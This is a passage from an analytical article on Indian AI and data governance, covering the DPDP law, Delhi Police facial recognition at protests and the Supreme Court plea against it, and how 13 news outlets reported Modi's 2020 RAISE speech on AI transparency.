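The law also needs a Data Protection Board to enforce it. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not finalised any appointments by 14 November, according to an official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports, however, that on the same day the government announced that companies could register as "consent managers", which are meant to give people more control over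 how their data is used.

This law has extra consent requirements for children. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) covers the government order that clarified them. A company that wanted to sell Modi's aptitude report today would have to plan for verifiable parental consent, which he did not mention in 2020. Consent would not solve everything, as the title of Shrivastava's *Consent Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests. A parent who agrees to a record when a child is six cannot know who will want to read it when the child is twenty and has to live with the result.

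### Facial recognition in Delhi

Police facial recognition is the hardest test because the state itself is the user. Kava and Karunakaran reported in *Explained* in July 2026 that India has no dedicated law on the technology. That month, Delhi Police used it at Jantar Mantar, the city's best-known protest site, during demonstrations led by a group called the Cockroach Janta Party.

On 18 August, the police defended their facial recognition system before the Supreme Court as a legitimate and proportionate way to keep order and prevent crime, according to Roy in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said it looked only for people with criminal records, ignored petty offences, and did not build profiles of everyone present. In a week it had identified 2,873 people, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each.

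If that is accurate, the police were not compiling a list of peaceful protesters. But they also told the court that the system held details of "accused persons", who may be innocent. *Responsible AI for All* explains that such software detects a face, measures its features and compares them with a stored gallery. The software therefore has to measure every face it detects before it can tell who is not on the list. The police may discard the measurements of everyone else at once, but the protesters have no way to check.

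The figure of 2,873 also does not show how many of the matches were wrong. The arithmetic of the aptitude report applies here too. When most people in a crowd are not on the list, even a low error rate can produce many false matches.

The list may have been wider at other times. During the February summit where Modi called for glass boxes, Delhi Police deployed more than 4,000 AI-enabled cameras across the city centre. Global Voices writes that the cameras checked faces against databases that included "repeat protesters".

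A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of Parliament, has asked the Supreme Court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law to authorise and regulate it. The court agreed on 13 August to hear the case, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). Rahim argues that the police acted in a "complete legal vacuum" and says they admitted in reply to a freedom of information request that they never assessed the effect on privacy. He wants the police to disclose their technology, databases and suppliers, and to let people see their own data and seek its deletion, which is close to what transparency and accountability would mean in practice.

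Other critics want more than disclosure. Amnesty International's statement at the end of the February summit, *Global/India*, calls for binding rules that prohibit technologies incompatible with human rights. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business. *Responsible AI for All* had already recommended that facial recognition always be voluntary and not be justified by greater efficiency alone. NITI Aayog funded that study but disclaimed its opinions.

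A strict consent rule would make it almost impossible for police to look for a wanted man in a crowd, so the government has a point if it resists one for policing. It has less excuse for the lack of an independent body to check who is on the watchlist and how often the system is wrong. *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) reported in October that Delhi Police was planning riot vans equipped with AI and a network of facial recognition cameras.

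## How the press reported the speech

Modi spent only 37 words on trust, but most Indian reports quoted all of them, often near the top. Of 13 reports compared with the published text, only two, by The Quint (2020) and Zee News (2020), mentioned his much longer proposal about children. The most likely reason is that many journalists worked from the government's summary and tweets, which omitted the proposal.

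### The official summary

The government's press release on PMINDIA is headlined "India to become global hub for Artificial Intelligence: PM". Modi had said "we want India to become" one, so the headline makes an aim sound like a forecast. Further down, the officials wrote more carefully that he "wished" India to become a hub.

The press summary left out the proposal about children, Modi's questions about idle resources and his remark on disability, although it mentioned traffic jams and sewage.

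The summary also left accountability out of the sentence on trust. In it, Modi calls algorithm transparency the key to trust and a collective responsibility, but in the speech he had called accountability equally important. The omission was probably careless, because the Prime Minister's Office tweeted the whole trust passage and the tweet appears further down the same web page. Still, anyone who read only the summary would learn that people should be able to see how AI works, but not that someone should answer for it.

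The officials also added to what Modi said, writing that he suggested using AI to "preserve the diversity of languages and dialects". In the text from the Embassy of India, Cairo, he praises that diversity and asks for AI to bridge language barriers. That is a different aim, because even a good translation app does not keep a small language alive.

Modi's personal Twitter account changed the message about trust slightly. In the speech he wanted to ensure trust "in how AI is used", while the tweet was about ensuring that "trust in AI is maintained", which implies that people already trust it.

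### Reports built from tweets

Modi was due to finish at 7:40 pm, according to IndiaAI's programme. The first timestamped reports appeared half an hour later and emphasised different parts of the speech. At 8:10 pm the broadcaster PTC News published Nath's *We must protect world against weaponisation of artificial intelligence by non-state actors* (2020), with the warning about weapons in the headline. (PTC updated the page in February 2021, so the first version may have been different.) A minute later the news agency ANI published *We want India to become a global hub for AI* (2020), which led with that goal.

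The Prime Minister's Office posted ten tweets about the speech, and ANI evidently used them. It quoted Modi as saying "Raise 2020 is a great effort", which matches the opening of one tweet, "#Raise2020 is a great effort", rather than the published text, "This is a great effort". ANI must also have had another source, because it quoted remarks that were in none of the tweets, such as his description of AI as a tribute to human intellect.

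The short report from another agency, Press Trust of India's *Must protect world against weaponisation of artificial intelligence* (2020), seems to come entirely from the tweets. Nine of the ten tweets cover everything the agency attributed to Modi. It wrote that AI had a big role in "sectors like" agriculture, urban infrastructure and disaster management. One tweet has the same phrase and the same three examples, whereas the published text lacks the phrase and has a longer list.

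No tweet mentioned children, which is enough to explain why the agency's 274-word report didn't either. The trust passage fitted into a single tweet, so the agency could quote it whole. The passage is about 3% of the speech, but the quotation and the opening sentence based on it make up about 22% of the report. Readers would have thought Modi talked about safeguards far more than he did.

Agencies have to be quick, and the tweets were accurate but incomplete. Other outlets then reprinted the agency's text. ThePrint's *Want India to become global hub for AI, says PM Modi* (2020) used it under a headline about the hub, although the first sentence was still about weapons. It also garbled the quotation, printing the hub line twice and omitting Modi's remark that many Indians were already working on AI. Zee News used the agency's text too and added more quotations at the end.

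A third agency, IANS, also led with the warning about weapons in *PM Modi cautions against weaponisation of AI by 'non-state actors'* (2020), and Business Insider India (2020) printed the same story. So the warning appeared at the top of several news sites mostly because a few agency editors chose to put it first.

IANS explained what "non-state actors" means. Its definition also covers many technology companies, but the agency did not discuss this.

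### After the full text came out

ANI published a second report at 11:09 pm, this time leading with the weaponisation of AI. By then it had the published text of the speech, and it copied the text's misspelling "weaponistion" into its headline, *We must protect world against weaponistion of AI by non-state actors* (2020). The second report was much longer than the first and covered Aadhaar, UPI, the five principles and the virtual laboratories, but not the proposal about children.

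Modi called human creativity and emotions "our greatest strength", meaning humanity's, but the news agency ANI mistakenly reported them as India's. The news site Lokmat Times published the ANI report automatically within eleven minutes, with a notice that no editor had reviewed it. The site's software seems to have deleted the agency's name even inside other words, because "organising" appeared as "orgsing".

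Press Trust of India also wrote a longer report, which The Tribune (2020) printed. Its first sentence gave accountability and transparency equal weight, as Modi had. The report mentioned sewage and climate change but again left out children. The agency also misquoted Modi's remark about the pandemic that "we reached out to people with help", changing "with" to "for", so the government seemed to be asking for help rather than giving it.

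### What the newspapers chose

The Hindu (2020) opened with the hub and then wrote that Modi stressed transparency and accountability "to protect against weaponisation". In the speech, however, Modi presented transparency and accountability as ways of earning trust, and he warned about weapons in a separate sentence. Explaining how a welfare system works can help someone wrongly refused benefits, but it won't stop a terrorist group with its own software. The Hindu printed all four sentences from the speech immediately after its paraphrase, so a careful reader could have spotted the difference.

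Urban Update (2020) reported that India aimed to become a hub through technology-based learning and skills, and that this would help the world with climate change and pollution. Modi spoke about education straight after mentioning the hub, but he did not say that education was how India would become one. The published text of the speech mentions climate change but not pollution.

Some of these differences may come from Modi himself, who may not have delivered the speech exactly as published. Nath, Zee News and The Tribune all included education in his list of sectors for AI, but the published text does not. The Hindu and Organiser's *RAISE 2020* (2020) both quoted him as saying "Even the smartest of AI". In the published text, that sentence begins with a lowercase "the", as if a word had dropped out. A recording would show whether he said "education" and "even". He may well have, but news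 outlets share so much material that three matching reports may have only one source.

Business Today's *RAISE 2020* (2020), published the next morning, reported that Modi "said India would become a global hub". The article clearly drew on the official summary, since it repeated the same long description of the summit almost word for word. It attributed the headline's forecast to Modi himself, although it quoted his actual words in the next paragraph.

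Business Today also joined two distant parts of the speech into one quotation. In it, Modi asks about bringing services to people's doorsteps and then wants human intelligence to stay ahead of AI, with no ellipsis to mark the more than 300 words missing in between. The missing words include the proposal about children and the whole trust passage. Business Today did not report Modi's call for algorithm transparency or his warning about weapons anywhere else.

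Organiser, a nationalist weekly, also left out the passage on trust. It wrote that Modi was committed to making India "the AI hub of the world", a stronger claim than "a global hub", the phrase in the speech. Organiser credited the Press Information Bureau, so the exaggeration may have come from the government.

### Who noticed the proposal about children?

The Quint, writing at 11:19 pm, covered safeguards best. It led with transparency and accountability and explained why they mattered, which the other outlets did not. It wrote that algorithms were helping to identify suspects and decide who got loans and insurance, and that most commercial ones were "blackboxes". It did not mention the hub or the warning about weapons.

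The article also described the proposal about children in some detail, including how parents, teachers and friends would observe them and keep a record. It presented this as part of Modi's plan for making better use of resources, though he had raised the two separately. More disappointingly, it did not address who would see the records or whether children could refuse, even though it had just criticized unaccountable algorithms.

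Zee News quoted only the end of the proposal, about the aptitude report and "human resource mapping". It left out the years of observation, so readers could have taken the aptitude report for the result of an ordinary school test.

The Indian Express probably put transparency first, as The Quint did. *Algorithm transparency* (2020), a set of notes from Officers Pulse for people taking civil service exams, refers readers to an Indian Express report with that phrase in its headline. According to the notes, Modi said that few things were as empowering and accessible as AI. In the published text he said this about making knowledge accessible, so the error came from either the newspaper or the notes.

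### No independent critics

None of the 13 reports quoted an independent critic. Reporters who quoted anyone besides Modi chose another speaker at the summit, usually Mukesh Ambani. The Hindu reported his call for rules on data, and Inc42's *Mukesh Ambani Pitches For New Regulation On Data Protection* (2020) placed it before anything Modi said. Ambani was worth quoting, but he was a guest of the organisers, and his company Reliance ran India's largest mobile network and had much to gain or lose from such rules.

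Reporters could easily have found critics. Six weeks later, the magazine Down To Earth interviewed Anushka Jain of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi. In the interview, *Facial recognition technology will hamper people's right to freedom of expression* (Sangomla, 2020), she said that the government's facial recognition project got little mainstream coverage because officials were going about it in "a sly manner". She was not discussing Modi's speech, but if a reporter had called her group on 5 October, it would probably have had something interesting to say about keeping a record of every child. The evening deadline is a fair excuse for leaving critics out of the first reports, but less so for the reports that appeared the next day.

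### Coverage abroad

Foreign coverage was thin. In Britain, Eastern Eye published *Must protect world against weaponisation of artificial intelligence* (2020) under Sarwar Alam's byline, but the article is the short Press Trust of India report with tiny changes, such as "India prime minister" for "Prime Minister".

India Global Business published an approving comment piece. The writer called the warning about weapons "valid" because "external players" were using the internet to destabilise and disrupt, but gave no examples. The writer also replaced Modi's AI hub with a "global IT hub", which India arguably was already, and said success was "assured" with collective responsibility, accountability and transparency, a much stronger claim than Modi had made.

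Both publications are for readers already interested in India. Searches found no reports by Reuters, the Chinese state agency Xinhua or the technology site The Register, though some may exist. Foreign editors had little reason to run the story, since Modi had announced no new money or law and spoke on the day Donald Trump left hospital after catching Covid-19.

Modi's speech at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was a much bigger story. Presidents and the heads of the leading AI companies attended, and some of those companies were spending billions of dollars in India. The Associated Press's *Modi pitches India as an artificial intelligence hub at the AI summit* (2026) led with the idea of India as a hub, as ANI had in 2020, but it also reported that India lagged in building its own large models. It described long queues and said the organisers had expelled a private university after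 a staff member passed off a Chinese robot dog as the university's own invention.

The Associated Press did not quote an independent expert on Modi's claims either. It also left out his call for a "glass box", which PMINDIA records him making at a separate leaders' session. The Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle reported that call and his point about accountability. In *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, Krishnan (2026), a correspondent for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, cited experts who warned against letting big technology companies influence the rules. He also pointed out that India was still working out how to enforce responsible AI at home, which none of the 2020 reports had discussed.

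### The 2020 reports side by side

| Outlet | Lead | Hub | Transparency | Weapons | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official summary, PMINDIA | Hub | Yes | Yes, without accountability | Yes | No |
| ANI, 8:11 pm | Hub | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ANI, 11:09 pm | Weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Press Trust of India, also in Eastern Eye | Weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Tribune | Weapons and accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
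| IANS | Weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Hindu | Hub, transparency and weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Quint | Transparency and accountability | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zee News | Weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in part |
| Business Today | Hub | Yes | No | No | No |
| India Global Business | Weapons | As an "IT hub" | Yes | Yes | No |
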